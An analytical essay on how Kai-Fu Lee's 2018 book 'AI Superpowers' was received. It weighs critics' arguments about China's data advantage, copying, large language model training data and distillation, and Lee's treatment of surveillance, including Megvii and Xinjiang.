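# Kai-Fu Lee's "AI Superpowers": how it was received and what held up

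## What the book argued and how it was first received

In *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* (Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, September 2018), the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and applying artificial intelligence (AI), and that the two countries would leave all others far behind. The later chapters discuss job losses and what Lee learned from having cancer.

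Lee founded Microsoft's research laboratory in China and later ran Google's Chinese business. Since 2009 he has headed the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, that the firm invests almost exclusively in China and that AI is its biggest field.

### The argument

Lee opens with the May 2017 match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's best player of the board game Go. In a first-chapter excerpt published by the Canadian broadcaster TVO, Lee calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into the space race. Less than two months after Ke's defeat, the Chinese government issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2017 Chinese investors supplied 48 percent of the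 world's venture funding for AI, exceeding the American share for the first time.

Lee argues that AlphaGo's victory favours China, even though AlphaGo was a Western product. His argument starts from deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo. A deep learning system is a network of many layers that trains on a very large number of examples, such as past loans and whether each borrower repaid, until it can predict the outcome of new cases. It handles one narrow task with one measurable goal, and it generally improves with more examples.

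Lee concludes from this that AI has undergone two shifts, according to UNAM's *AI Superpowers* (2020), a detailed summary of the book from Mexico's national university. The first is from an age of discovery, when elite researchers in North America made the breakthroughs, to an age of implementation, when companies apply known methods to lending, medical diagnosis or translation. Lee borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Andrew Ng to describe this shift: after electricity was discovered, people spent decades putting it to use. The second shift is from expertise to data. Lee argues that once everyone knows the basic method, an algorithm built by average engineers with a lot of data will beat one built by brilliant engineers with less.

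SuperSummary's study guide to *AI Superpowers* quotes Lee's list of the four "building blocks" a country needs under those conditions: data, entrepreneurs, AI scientists and a helpful government. Lee thought China was well placed on each.

- **Data.** At the Council on Foreign Relations Lee estimated that a Chinese app had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and learned three to four times as much about each, because people in China paid, ate and travelled through their phones. He rounded this to a tenfold difference. This is the data advantage.
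- **Entrepreneurs.** Years of ruthless competition had produced founders whom Lee calls gladiators.
- **Engineers.** Lee conceded that the United States had ten times as many of the very best, a group of perhaps a thousand people. Among the next hundred thousand he thought China had more.
- **Government.** Beijing set the goal and local officials competed to subsidise companies, while American politics punished any public money that went to waste.

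Lee's argument depends mainly on these two shifts, which make original research, which China lacked, less important and China's existing strengths more important. He told the same audience that his premise, that there would be no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if one came. He counted only one real breakthrough in the field's first six decades and said another was possible within ten years, but he did not know how likely it was.

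Lee's list of what a country needs also leaves out computing power, although according to UNAM he says a successful algorithm needs it, along with data and engineers. This omission was easy to overlook in 2018 because anyone with money could buy the chips.

### The four waves and the forecast

In *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book for Fortune, Lee (2018) divides the technology into four waves that move at different speeds, rather than treating it as one race with one winner. Internet AI learns from clicks and purchases, and the Chinese news app Toutiao uses it to choose stories for each reader. Business AI learns from records companies already keep, as when the Chinese lender Smart Finance approves small loans almost entirely by algorithm. Perception AI adds cameras and microphones, and let a KFC restaurant in China take payment by scanning a customer's face. Autonomous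 AI moves and handles things. Lee's own firm had backed a $300,000 dishwashing robot, which he reckoned would pay for itself in a year and a half at a restaurant with five dishwashers.

For each wave, Lee estimated the balance between the two countries in numbers, both at the time and five years later. *The Four Waves Of AI* (Brown, 2021), a post by an investor at the venture firm Bowery Capital, reports the following figures, with China's share first in each pair.

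| Wave | Balance in 2018 (China–US) | Lee's forecast five years on (China–US) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Even | 60–40 |
| Business AI | United States far ahead | 30–70 |
| Perception AI | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous AI | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Lee's forecast for China was more modest than the book's reputation suggests. He expected the United States to keep a commanding lead in business AI after five years, and China to do no better than tie in vehicles and robots. He predicted a clear Chinese win only in perception, where China already led.

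Reports of the book gave different timelines for China pulling ahead overall. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, a notice of a talk Lee gave at the engineering school, puts China ahead of the United States in as few as two years. Chandler (2018), in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, puts it ahead within a decade. The table's horizon is five years. The forecast fell due in 2020 on the shortest of these timelines and runs to 2028 on the longest.

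They may also have had different things in mind. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee said that China had arguably already moved ahead in using AI and making money from it, while its technology was "still substantially behind". Someone reporting on the use of AI would therefore give a shorter horizon than someone reporting on the technology.

### The welcome

An early review, *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, called the book comprehensive, consequential and readable. McGregor, an American writer on Chinese business and a friend of Lee's, urged Western policymakers who dwell on the limits of China's system to study Lee's account of how local officials, under pressure from the Party, poured money into start-ups. He admitted that he had known almost nothing about AI beforehand, so his praise counts for more on Chinese business than on the technology.

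Clay Chandler, Fortune's executive editor for Asia, thought the book "well worth reading in full" and accepted Lee's authority on the subject. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, named it when Politico asked for the best book he had read that year. AI4K12's *AI Super Powers*, a page for schoolteachers, reprints his answer, which is more about economic upheaval than about China. The book's promotional website, *AI Superpowers*, quotes The Guardian's praise of "a superb and very timely survey" and also The Economist's verdict that the book was "thought-provoking, if not altogether convincing."

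Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international security, took the thesis much further in a 2019 essay for The National Interest, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* He called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in both military and commercial uses of AI, and expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years and China to pass it quickly after that. He cited many indicators, including that WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States, that Chinese teams took the top five places in an international face recognition contest, and that China produced nearly three times as many computer science graduates as the United States.

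Many of these indicators measure the size of China's market or its output of papers, patents and graduates, and Allison warned that patents vary in quality. He was also not wholly independent of Lee, who had guided his tour of Beijing's technology district. Like Lee, he wrote that China had the advantage if the next decade was one of implementation, and the United States did if it brought new breakthroughs. He also underrated computing power, as Lee had, and said outright that in AI "brainpower matters more than computing power."

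### The quarrel over copying

Two economists recommended the book, or half of it, but sharply criticized its contents. Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy institute in Washington, reviewed it under the title *AI Superpowers* in the New York Journal of Books. He found the first half "extremely accessible and informative" and singled out the idea of an age of implementation as one of its best, but dismissed the second half, on jobs, as bad economics. Preston McAfee, in *Review of AI Superpowers*, called the book a great read and strongly recommended it, but complained that Lee argued mostly from anecdote and made forecasts "with no data whatsoever behind them". McAfee had ties to both the American and Chinese technology industries, having been chief economist at Yahoo and at Microsoft, a research director at Google, and an adviser to an institute that Alibaba created.

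Both objected to Lee's account of how Chinese internet companies grew strong. Lee accepts that they began by copying. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that only 0.2 percent of people in China were online in 1996, so founders could learn only from American products. In an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek, reprinted in *The race for AI supremacy* (2018), he called copying "the best training ever" and described copycats as a pyramid in which most, at the base, fail because they never learn to build a good product, while the few who do learn build formidable companies. His example is Wang Xing, who cloned Facebook, Twitter and Groupon before building Meituan Dianping, a giant in food delivery and local services.

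Lee argued that competition turns copying into a strength. Where anyone may copy anything, a good idea protects its inventor for only a few weeks, so a company survives by improving faster than its imitators or by doing costly physical work that they cannot easily match. Silicon Valley frowns on copying, which Lee thought had made its companies slow. He thought this also explained why American firms failed in China. They sent sales managers who wanted to beat a quota and go home after two years, while their Chinese rivals were run by founders who owned most of their companies and wanted to destroy every competitor.

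Atkinson replied that much of this copying was theft. He complained that Lee speaks fondly of "copykittens" and "borrowing" when the cases include a knock-off Disneyland and a perfect copy of Google's search engine. He argued that Chinese founders had violated patents and copyrights while their government hobbled or banned American competitors. Atkinson put the loss to the United States at over $600 billion a year, but that figure covers stolen intellectual property in general, so we can infer little from it about internet start-ups. The charge of theft also fits some cases better than others, because copyright covers code, text and images but not business ideas such as selling group discounts. Much of the copying Lee admires is of business ideas, though he is too relaxed about the copying of protected work.

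McAfee agreed with Lee about the history. He wrote that every developing country has copied the leaders, and that people laughed at Japanese cars and cameras before they bought them. But he disagreed with Lee about what would follow. Companies in the book compete through fraud, smears and getting the police to arrest a competitor, and McAfee thought that companies that win this way keep doing it. He expected a scandal like that of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting. The Economist's reviewer was less certain, writing in *The gladiator’s edge* (2018) that China had only about thirty years' experience of capitalism, too few to show whether competition without rules works better than competition with them.

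McAfee then proposed a test. If fierce competition rather than protection explained why Chinese companies had beaten Silicon Valley in China, they should also be winning in neutral countries such as Indonesia, Iceland and Egypt. Instead, Google, Facebook, eBay and Uber had done well everywhere except China, and Chinese internet companies had done much worse outside it. Huawei and Xiaomi sold phones around the world, but McAfee attributed their success to their hardware.

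This was a strong reading of the evidence in 2018, but it did not quite prove that protection explained the companies' success at home. Lee also attributed that success to local companies' better understanding of Chinese users, who he said were different. That understanding would not help them abroad, so their failures there fit his explanation too. The failures did weaken his claim that competition in China's "coliseum" had made these companies stronger in general.

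Chinese companies later succeeded abroad, including two, TikTok and Pinduoduo, that Lee had told his New York audience they had probably never heard of. TikTok, whose owner ByteDance also makes Toutiao, passed a billion monthly users in 2021. Pinduoduo's parent company launched the shopping app Temu in the United States in 2022, where the Chinese-founded clothing seller Shein was already popular. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot topped Apple's American download chart. TikTok is harder to dismiss than Temu and Shein, which rely on cheap Chinese manufacturing and so could be set aside as McAfee set aside Huawei. It succeeded against Facebook and YouTube in their own markets because of its recommendations, which are internet AI in Lee's sense. Lee had not foreseen that either. Chandler reports that he expected American companies to keep their lead in rich countries and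 Chinese ones to do better in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

So McAfee's premise no longer holds, and Lee was right that this environment could produce companies able to win anywhere. The question about protection remains open. China has blocked Facebook and YouTube since 2009, so ByteDance did not have to compete with them at home as it grew. Protection from foreign companies may have given it time to develop while competition with other Chinese companies made it better, and its success abroad doesn't show how much each contributed. Other governments have since restricted foreign apps too. India banned TikTok in 2020, and in 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app's American business or face a ban.

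The other main disputes were over whether China's data gave its companies better AI, how Lee dealt with surveillance, and how large China's lead was or would become.

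## Whether China's data gave it an advantage

Lee wrote that the amount of data "becomes decisive" for how well an algorithm works, but only above a threshold of computing power and engineering talent. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding quote this in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, their November 2018 review of the book for Foreign Affairs. A company with weak engineers or too few chips can't make good use of its data. But when two companies have enough of both, Lee thought, the one with more data will have the better product.

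At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee explained how this would work for a lender. After an app has made a million loans, 3 percent of its borrowers might default. As it makes three million more and learns from each one, the default rate gradually falls. The app also improves when it has more data on each borrower, because a deep network can find patterns that no loan officer would look for. Lee's example was the charge left in the applicant's phone battery, which is slightly correlated with repayment.

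Lee estimated that China had a tenfold data advantage because it had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, and because "super-apps" such as WeChat recorded so much about each user, even doctors' appointments and tax returns. Coyne (2020), in *China's oceans of everyday data*, quotes the book's description of the result as "oceans of new data about the real world". This was the basis for Lee's slogan that if data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia.

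### What the critics disputed

McAfee doubted that China had much of a lead even in payment records, Lee's favourite example. Visa's transactions were similar in scale to WeChat Pay's, and WeChat Pay and Alipay held most of China's mobile payment data, which limited its value to everyone else. He also thought Lee had misunderstood companies that "went heavy" by running their own deliveries. Lee valued the data this produced, but McAfee thought the main advantage came from the market itself, because restaurants join the service that has the customers and customers use the service that has the restaurants. Rivals would therefore struggle to break in even if the service collected no data.

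Chinese companies also had trouble using their data. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, insiders at Tencent, which owns WeChat, said the company struggled to combine data from its own departments, for both bureaucratic and technical reasons. This matters for Lee's claim about depth, because knowing what someone eats and how they travel helps only if the same algorithm can use both records.

Atkinson, in the New York Journal of Books, questioned how much the extra data was worth. In training a program to tell cats from dogs, he wrote, one more picture helps far more when the system already has a million than when it has a billion. Suppose, as an invented example, that the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pictures, and that a million pictures give an error rate of 10 percent. Going from a million pictures to ten million would cut the error rate from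 10 percent to about 3.2 percent, while going from a billion to ten billion would cut it from about 0.3 percent to 0.1 percent.

Lee's tenfold advantage would therefore matter most where data is scarce and least between internet giants that already have billions of examples. Even for those giants it would have some value, since a gain of a fifth of a percent is valuable to a company that places billions of advertisements.

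McAfee also argued that some data loses its value much faster than other data. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge that someone tagged fifty years ago is nearly as useful as one tagged today. A search for pickup trucks is little help in predicting what the same person wants a year later, and news data loses half its value in less than a day. A smaller company can build up enough long-lasting data over time, but when data loses its value quickly, the amount that arrives each day matters most, which favours the company with the most users. McAfee conceded that more data is decisive in web search, one of the main uses of internet AI, because people keep looking for new songs and videos and the company with the most searches spots them first.

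The strongest objection to comparing data with oil is that data is hard to reuse. Saudi oil can fuel a car anywhere, but Zwetsloot and colleagues argued that a data set mostly helps to answer questions about what it covers. They granted that foreign companies would struggle to match Chinese ones at predicting which news stories Chinese readers want, but saw no reason to expect that skill to help China with much else. McAfee used Lee's own explanation of why American companies failed in China to make the same point. If Chinese users are so unusual that only local companies can please them, McAfee argued, data about them will be nearly useless for pleasing anyone else.

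### Sheehan's five dimensions

Matt Sheehan, a former World Post correspondent in China, tried to replace the single total with a more careful comparison. In *Much Ado About Data* (2019), published by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank in Chicago, he compared data to labour. A country with many workers doesn't necessarily have a strong economy, because their skills and mobility matter too. He divided data into five dimensions, and the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* reported which country he put ahead in each.

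| Dimension | Meaning | Ahead in 2019 | Sheehan's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users a company learns from | Tied | WeChat grew fast at home but had only 1.1 billion users; Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide |
| Depth | How many kinds of behaviour the data covers | China | Phones recorded bike trips, meals and appointments as well as online habits |
| Quality | Accuracy, and storage in a form computers can use | United States | American hospitals, companies and agencies had more reliable records and had digitised far more of them |
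| Diversity | The range of people the data covers | United States | Google and Facebook had users of many more languages, ethnicities and nationalities |
| Access | Whether developers can get data from public spaces | China | Chinese cities shared camera and traffic data with private companies |

Sheehan called these judgements relatively subjective, and he did not measure any of the five. But his row on quantity exposes a weakness in Lee's tenfold figure, which depends on Chinese apps having more users than their American equivalents as well as collecting more data on each one. The largest American companies draw most of their users from abroad. If those users offset China's larger population, Chinese apps have an advantage only in the depth of their data.

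Lee would not have objected to the row on quality, since he expected the United States to stay ahead in business AI, partly because its companies kept their data in more standard forms. On diversity, Sheehan partly supported Lee against McAfee. China's users range from the rich of Shanghai, whose habits resemble those of rich Singaporeans, to poor farmers in Guizhou, who have more in common with people in parts of Indonesia or India. Although data about them is of little use in Norway, it might therefore be useful in other developing countries.

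*The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concluded that neither country had a general advantage in data and that only comparisons within a particular sector made sense. A second CSET paper, *Messier than Oil*, examined military uses of AI, to which Graham Allison and others had extended the argument. It found that commercial data, and models trained on it, transfer poorly to military uses, which need data from the environment where the system will operate. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the second paper by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn nothing about crossing a shelled landscape from the traffic data of civilian cars. This finding counts more against people who applied the data advantage to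 defence policy than against Lee, who was writing about commercial products.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told the South China Morning Post that the "myth" of a Chinese data advantage was strengthening the case against privacy regulation in the United States. In his review, for example, Atkinson concluded that the United States should not follow Europe in making less data available, even though he doubted that more data was always better.

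### Text for language models

Everyone in this argument was discussing the kind of AI Lee described, which learns a single task from records of past outcomes. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learn differently. Fortune (2025) explains that developers break text from books, articles and websites into short pieces and train the model to predict what comes next. Nobody has to label the examples, because the next word is already in the text. To predict the next word of a chemistry textbook or a court judgment, a model has to learn some chemistry or law, so developers want good writing on as many subjects as possible.

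The data in which Lee thought China was richest consists mostly of records like those of takeaway orders. A model could learn a great deal about takeaway orders from a billion such records, but they would be little help with anything else because they contain no explanations, arguments or computer code.

China is at a disadvantage in text, since the web has much less Chinese than English. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) cites figures from the internet tracker W3Techs, which put Chinese at 1.3 percent of web content and English at nearly half. W3Techs counts websites, however, and Chinese has a larger share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages from which many developers take their training text. In 2024 Chinese made up 5.2 percent of the archive and English 43.2 percent, about eight times as much, according to Table.Media's *Sinolytics Radar*.

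Part of the reason is that so much of Chinese life takes place inside apps, which Lee had counted as a strength. Tencent and ByteDance do not share data from WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, with outside developers. The two companies can train on what people write on their own networks, but start-ups have to use lower-quality sources.

Chinese developers have complained for years about a lack of good Chinese text. In February 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, the Financial Times reported that analysts saw this shortage as a barrier to building a rival. Language Log's *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI* quotes the article, which also said that an earlier chatbot from the search company Baidu could not say when Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, was born. Two years later, Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University and the company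 OpenCSG, wrote that the scarcity of high-quality Chinese data sets often limited the performance of Chinese models. They had a reason to stress the need, because they were releasing such data sets themselves, some filtered from the web and some written by machine in the style of textbooks. But The Next Web reported the same complaint from Chinese experts in August 2026.

The Next Web goes further and attributes part of the gap between Chinese and American models to the shortage. The shortage probably explains only a small part of the gap, because Chinese developers can use English text too. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, examined 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, and many had been trained only on Chinese data. Later developers, including DeepSeek, trained their models on both languages. A shortage of Chinese text should hurt a model most on Chinese subjects and in Chinese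 dialects, and much less in mathematics or programming.

DeepSeek also counts against Lee's original claim. If users' data decided who built the best models, the leading Chinese developers should all have been companies with hugely popular apps, but DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and had no popular app until it released its chatbot.

Sheehan suggested in 2019 that data might come to matter less, pointing to AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned by playing against itself instead of studying human games. He wrote that if such methods proved widely useful, user data would become somewhat less important, and advanced chips and research talent more so. DeepMind had announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, five months after the match that opens Lee's book and almost a year before the book came out. Developers now use a related method to improve LLMs. The model attempts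 many problems in mathematics or programming, a computer checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever worked. This requires a lot of computing but no user data, so Sheehan's remark has held up better than Lee's threshold.

Developers can also get training data from other companies' models. In distillation, they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can supply worked answers they could not find on the web. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. One American official said Washington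 saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. By either account, some of the most useful training data for Chinese LLMs came from American models rather than Chinese consumers.

### Data as a factor of production

The Chinese government has meanwhile tried to get more use out of the country's data. In April 2020 it declared data a "factor of production" alongside land, labour, capital and technology. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes the measures that followed. A National Data Administration has overseen the effort since 2023. Companies can buy and sell data sets on government-run exchanges, and since January 2024 they have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts.

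The results are mixed. Official exchanges handled or registered about 20 percent of data transactions in 2024, up from under 5 percent in 2021, but most companies still trade data privately. Many of the data sets on local exchanges are duplicates or low quality, and 85 percent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete in 2023. The big technology companies are reluctant to share data they consider a competitive advantage. In June 2026 the government stopped approving new securities backed by data, partly because local governments were using them to get around debt limits. Sheehan's distinction between having data and having it in usable form still applies.

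The Commission's staff argue that this matters because the scarce kind of data has changed. Leading developers have largely exhausted the open web, so public text gives none of them much advantage. Companies and institutions hold the data that is still scarce: industrial records, specialised databases, and measurements from machines and sensors. China's programmes target this data. In June 2026 the National Data Administration announced a plan to build training data sets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, self-driving vehicles and other fields. In July, developers unveiled Aocang, a collection of scientific material for training AI models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026).

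This would base Lee's argument on data from factories instead of phones. China has a vast manufacturing industry with many robots already at work, and each robot can produce data for training others. State-funded centres in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere now employ people to teach robots how to move. This is a plausible advantage in what Lee called autonomous AI, the wave in which he expected China at best to catch up. But the Commission's staff say only that China "could" build on it, and they give no measurements showing that it has led to better robots.

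Lee has conceded little. In an April 2023 interview published by the investment firm Baillie Gifford, he stood by the comparison with oil. Five months after ChatGPT's release, he based his defence on mobile apps, saying that Chinese people were still spending more time on them than Americans. He did accept that China's internet giants could no longer do whatever they wanted, now that regulators had curbed them and a new law protected personal information. The interviewer was a former colleague, and a Baillie Gifford trust had invested in two of Lee's funds, so he did not face hard questions.

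### How internet AI turned out

Lee's reasoning fits recommendation systems much better than it fits LLMs. Choosing the next video is a narrow task with a measurable goal, such as minutes watched. Every swipe provides another example, and companies constantly need new ones because tastes and news change quickly. ByteDance got them from Toutiao and then from Douyin. Even Lee's critics accepted that Chinese companies would be hard to beat at predicting what Chinese users wanted.

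McAfee was unimpressed by Toutiao. He compared it with Techmeme, an American site whose algorithm kept promoting pictures of scantily clad women until the site brought in human editors, and concluded that news showed AI's weakness rather than its strength. TikTok does rely on human moderators, but its recommendations were good enough that YouTube and Facebook's owner, Meta, copied its stream of short videos.

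TikTok's success abroad supports Lee's forecast for internet AI more than his reason for it. ByteDance gained some American users in 2017 by buying Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, but it still had far less data about Americans than Facebook or YouTube did. It took users from both anyway, which the quantity of data can't explain. ByteDance may have learned in China how to build a good recommendation system and then applied that skill elsewhere. If so, Chinese users' data helped indirectly, by giving its engineers experience. The format also helped, since someone who watches dozens of short videos in an hour reveals their tastes much faster than someone who watches one long one.

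In 2018 Lee rated China and the United States even in internet AI, and he expected China to lead by 60 to 40 about five years later. There is no agreed way to measure such a share, but roughly even is a fairer score than 60 to 40. Chinese companies led in short video, but Google still dominates search almost everywhere outside China, and McAfee had picked search as the service where having more data is decisive.

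## How Lee treated surveillance and privacy

Part of Lee's case rested on people in China accepting data collection, because companies can learn only from data they can collect. In a 2018 interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, he said most Chinese users would trade "some degree of privacy for convenience", which made data easier to acquire. He told the American television programme *60 Minutes* much the same in January 2019. In an extra clip, which CBS News published as *China's greatest natural resource may be its data*, he attributed the difference between Chinese and American attitudes partly to culture and partly to Americans' longer experience with technology.

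Lee said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese people were learning about privacy and starting to ask for it. But he thought any gain in privacy meant giving up some convenience, safety or social good. As a cancer patient, he would happily donate all his medical records, though he would not want photos of his family shared. He thought a city with a lot of crime might reasonably accept cameras that a safer one would refuse, and he said he was not judging which choice was right.

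Lee expected China, Europe and the United States to end up with different privacy laws. He disliked Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *From Discovery to Implementation*, he told WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, that people tire of the regulation's pop-up windows and just click yes. He conceded that Chinese law did little for individual privacy, but thought it was tough on companies that sold data. In PBS's *Kai-Fu Lee on the Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he said China would have jailed more people over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained millions of Facebook users' data without their consent.

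In the book's chapter on the four waves of AI, Lee writes that Chinese people are more willing to let companies record their faces and voices, and mentions a 2017 law that penalizes selling personal data. He says there is no right answer to how much surveillance people should accept in exchange for convenience and safety.

Lee also argues that the Chinese government's approach, which he calls "techno-utilitarian", gives the country "a certain advantage" in preparing for AI (quoted in the design magazine ndion). His main example is self-driving cars. If they would save lives overall, he expects Beijing to allow them before engineers have removed every fatal fault, and to deal with lost jobs and ethical questions as they arise.

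### What the critics found missing

Lee illustrates perception AI with a supermarket trolley that recognises a shopper's face, greets the shopper by name and works out a shopping list from past purchases. In *Techno Dystopia*, a review for the Hong Kong literary journal Cha, Zhang objected that Lee never considers what an authoritarian government with no checks on its power could do with the same technology. Zhang also thought that Lee's praise of Beijing's speed amounted, perhaps unwittingly, to a case against democracy. In response, Zhang pointed to the Chinese bicycle-sharing start-ups Lee had admired, many of which soon failed and left their bikes littering the streets.

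Zhang is right about the trolley, though Lee does mention surveillance elsewhere. Lee treats it as a bargain in which customers give up some privacy to a service and get something in return. He says very little about people whom the state watches for their religion or politics, and who get nothing in return.

In a review reprinted by the Star Tribune, The Economist's reviewer called values "the missing character" in the book. The reviewer also doubted that Chinese people would keep tolerating government surveillance as they grew richer.

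McAfee suspected that the Chinese Communist Party had approved the book. He found its rare criticisms of the government mild, and thought a sentence saying that China does not intend to use its strength in AI to colonise other countries sounded like it was added to please a censor. He offered no evidence beyond the wording. An American publisher does not need Beijing's permission, but a mainland Chinese edition, which also appeared in 2018, has to satisfy China's publishing controls.

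A simpler explanation is that Lee lives and invests in China and had reason to be careful. In 2013 Chinese social media sites silenced his accounts for three days after he criticised censorship. When Elizabeth Economy, a China scholar, asked him at the Council on Foreign Relations about AI as a tool of repression, he replied only that no government consulted him and that he was happy to be left alone. Asked on *60 Minutes* about governments using AI to crush dissent, he said his firm did not invest in that area and had not studied the problem deeply.

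This may excuse his silence, but readers still need the information he left out. Lee was also writing about business, but that is a weak defence for perception AI, because the police were among its biggest customers.

Lee did defend the Chinese state on one point. He told CBS News that the data passing through China's telecom companies was "too large and too raw" for AI, and that he did not think anyone in government was mining data from the internet or commerce. He called the difference from the United States "a matter of degree", saying that American officials could already see Visa and Mastercard transactions for tax purposes. But American officials generally need a summons to get an individual's card records, and a court can review it. Fortune's *Big Data Meets Big Brother* (2017) reported that China's central bank had ordered mobile payment companies to connect to a central clearing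 house where regulators could see their transactions.

### Megvii

Lee's statement that his firm did not invest in such technology is hard to reconcile with its stake in Megvii, the Beijing company that makes the face recognition system Face++. The same *60 Minutes* report, CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, named Face++ as one of his investments and showed it labelling people on a street. Megvii's software was used to unlock phones and check identities at banks, but also by police. According to Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018), Megvii wanted to build "the eyes and the brain" of Chinese cities and extend police powers "beyond what is humanly possible". Lee may have meant that Sinovation did not fund tools designed for crushing dissent, but investors have little control over whom police search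 for once a company has sold them face recognition.

In May 2019 the Human Rights Watch report *China's Algorithms of Repression* described a phone app used by police in Xinjiang, the western region where, by credible estimates, the government was holding up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. The researchers had obtained a copy of the app and hired a security company to reverse engineer it. The app connects officers to a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which links a person's identity card number to records of their phone's location, car's movements and electricity use. The platform alerts officers to investigate anything it classes as irregular, such as a phone registered to someone else or a trip abroad that has lasted over 30 days, and some of the people it flags are sent to the camps.

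Many of these checks are simple rules that don't need deep learning. Police can match records to a name without training a model on them, so Lee's point about raw data offered little reassurance.

Human Rights Watch first said the app used Face++ to compare faces with identity photographs. Megvii had already denied any connection with the platform, and later that month it said nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the code. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code was inoperable and published a correction saying that Megvii did not seem to have collaborated on that version of the app.

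The correction did not cover Megvii's other work. According to the Press Herald, Megvii told reporters that it had licensed Face++ to CETC for government services such as paying bills. CETC is the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiary supplied the platform. Dai's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war* quotes Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, as saying "Our intentions are pure." In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Megvii and seven other Chinese technology companies, including rivals SenseTime and Yitu, on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The department cited repression in Xinjiang but did not publish its evidence against each company, so outsiders can't tell what part Megvii played.

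Lee himself caused the next scandal in September 2020, when he told a forum in Beijing that Sinovation had helped Megvii find early partners, including the payments company Ant Group and the selfie app Meitu, and that Megvii had collected face data from them. Two years earlier he had told PBS that sharing private data could put people in jail. Mo (2020) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee's Remarks Set Off Firestorm Over Facial Recognition* that all three companies denied exchanging any such data. Lee apologised to them, and Sinovation said the partners had run Megvii's software on their own servers. Ant had a strong motive to deny the story because it was preparing what many expected to be the largest stock market listing in history, but nobody has produced evidence that Lee's original account was true.

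Chinese social media users were angry anyway. Global Times' *Companies 'must be open' about personal data collection* (2020) reported that they asked who was analysing their faces and whether companies could store the facial data safely. It also quoted the economist Liu Gang, who said that no Chinese law clearly prohibited the use of users' data and that this had helped the AI industry grow quickly. Lee had made a similar argument, but much of the public now saw the weak rules as a problem.

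### Did Chinese users really mind less?

Lee could have seen this reaction coming. In March 2018, six months before his book came out, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said at another Beijing forum that Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy and often willing to trade it for convenience, safety or efficiency. His remark, which was almost exactly Lee's claim, infuriated many Chinese internet users.

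Surveys are a better guide to public opinion than angry posts, which come only from people who choose to write them. In 2019 the political scientist Genia Kostka and two colleagues asked over 6,000 internet users in four countries whether they accepted facial recognition. In China 67 percent did, compared with 50 percent in Britain, 48 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Germany. So Lee was right about the direction of the difference, even if some Chinese respondents were reluctant to criticise a technology their government uses. But the 19-percentage-point difference between China and the United States is too small to show that their cultures are opposites.

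Acceptance of the technology had limits. In another 2019 survey, by a research centre at a Guangzhou newspaper, 74 percent of respondents wanted the option of proving their identity in some other way.

The Economist's forecast about wealth has less support. An earlier survey by Kostka found that about 80 percent of Chinese internet users approved of social credit systems, which reward or punish people for their behaviour, and that richer, better educated and urban people approved most. They may have had the most to gain, since some commercial schemes let people with good scores skip deposits on rentals. People pushed back more against companies in the years after the book, but these figures are not evidence that rising incomes were the cause.

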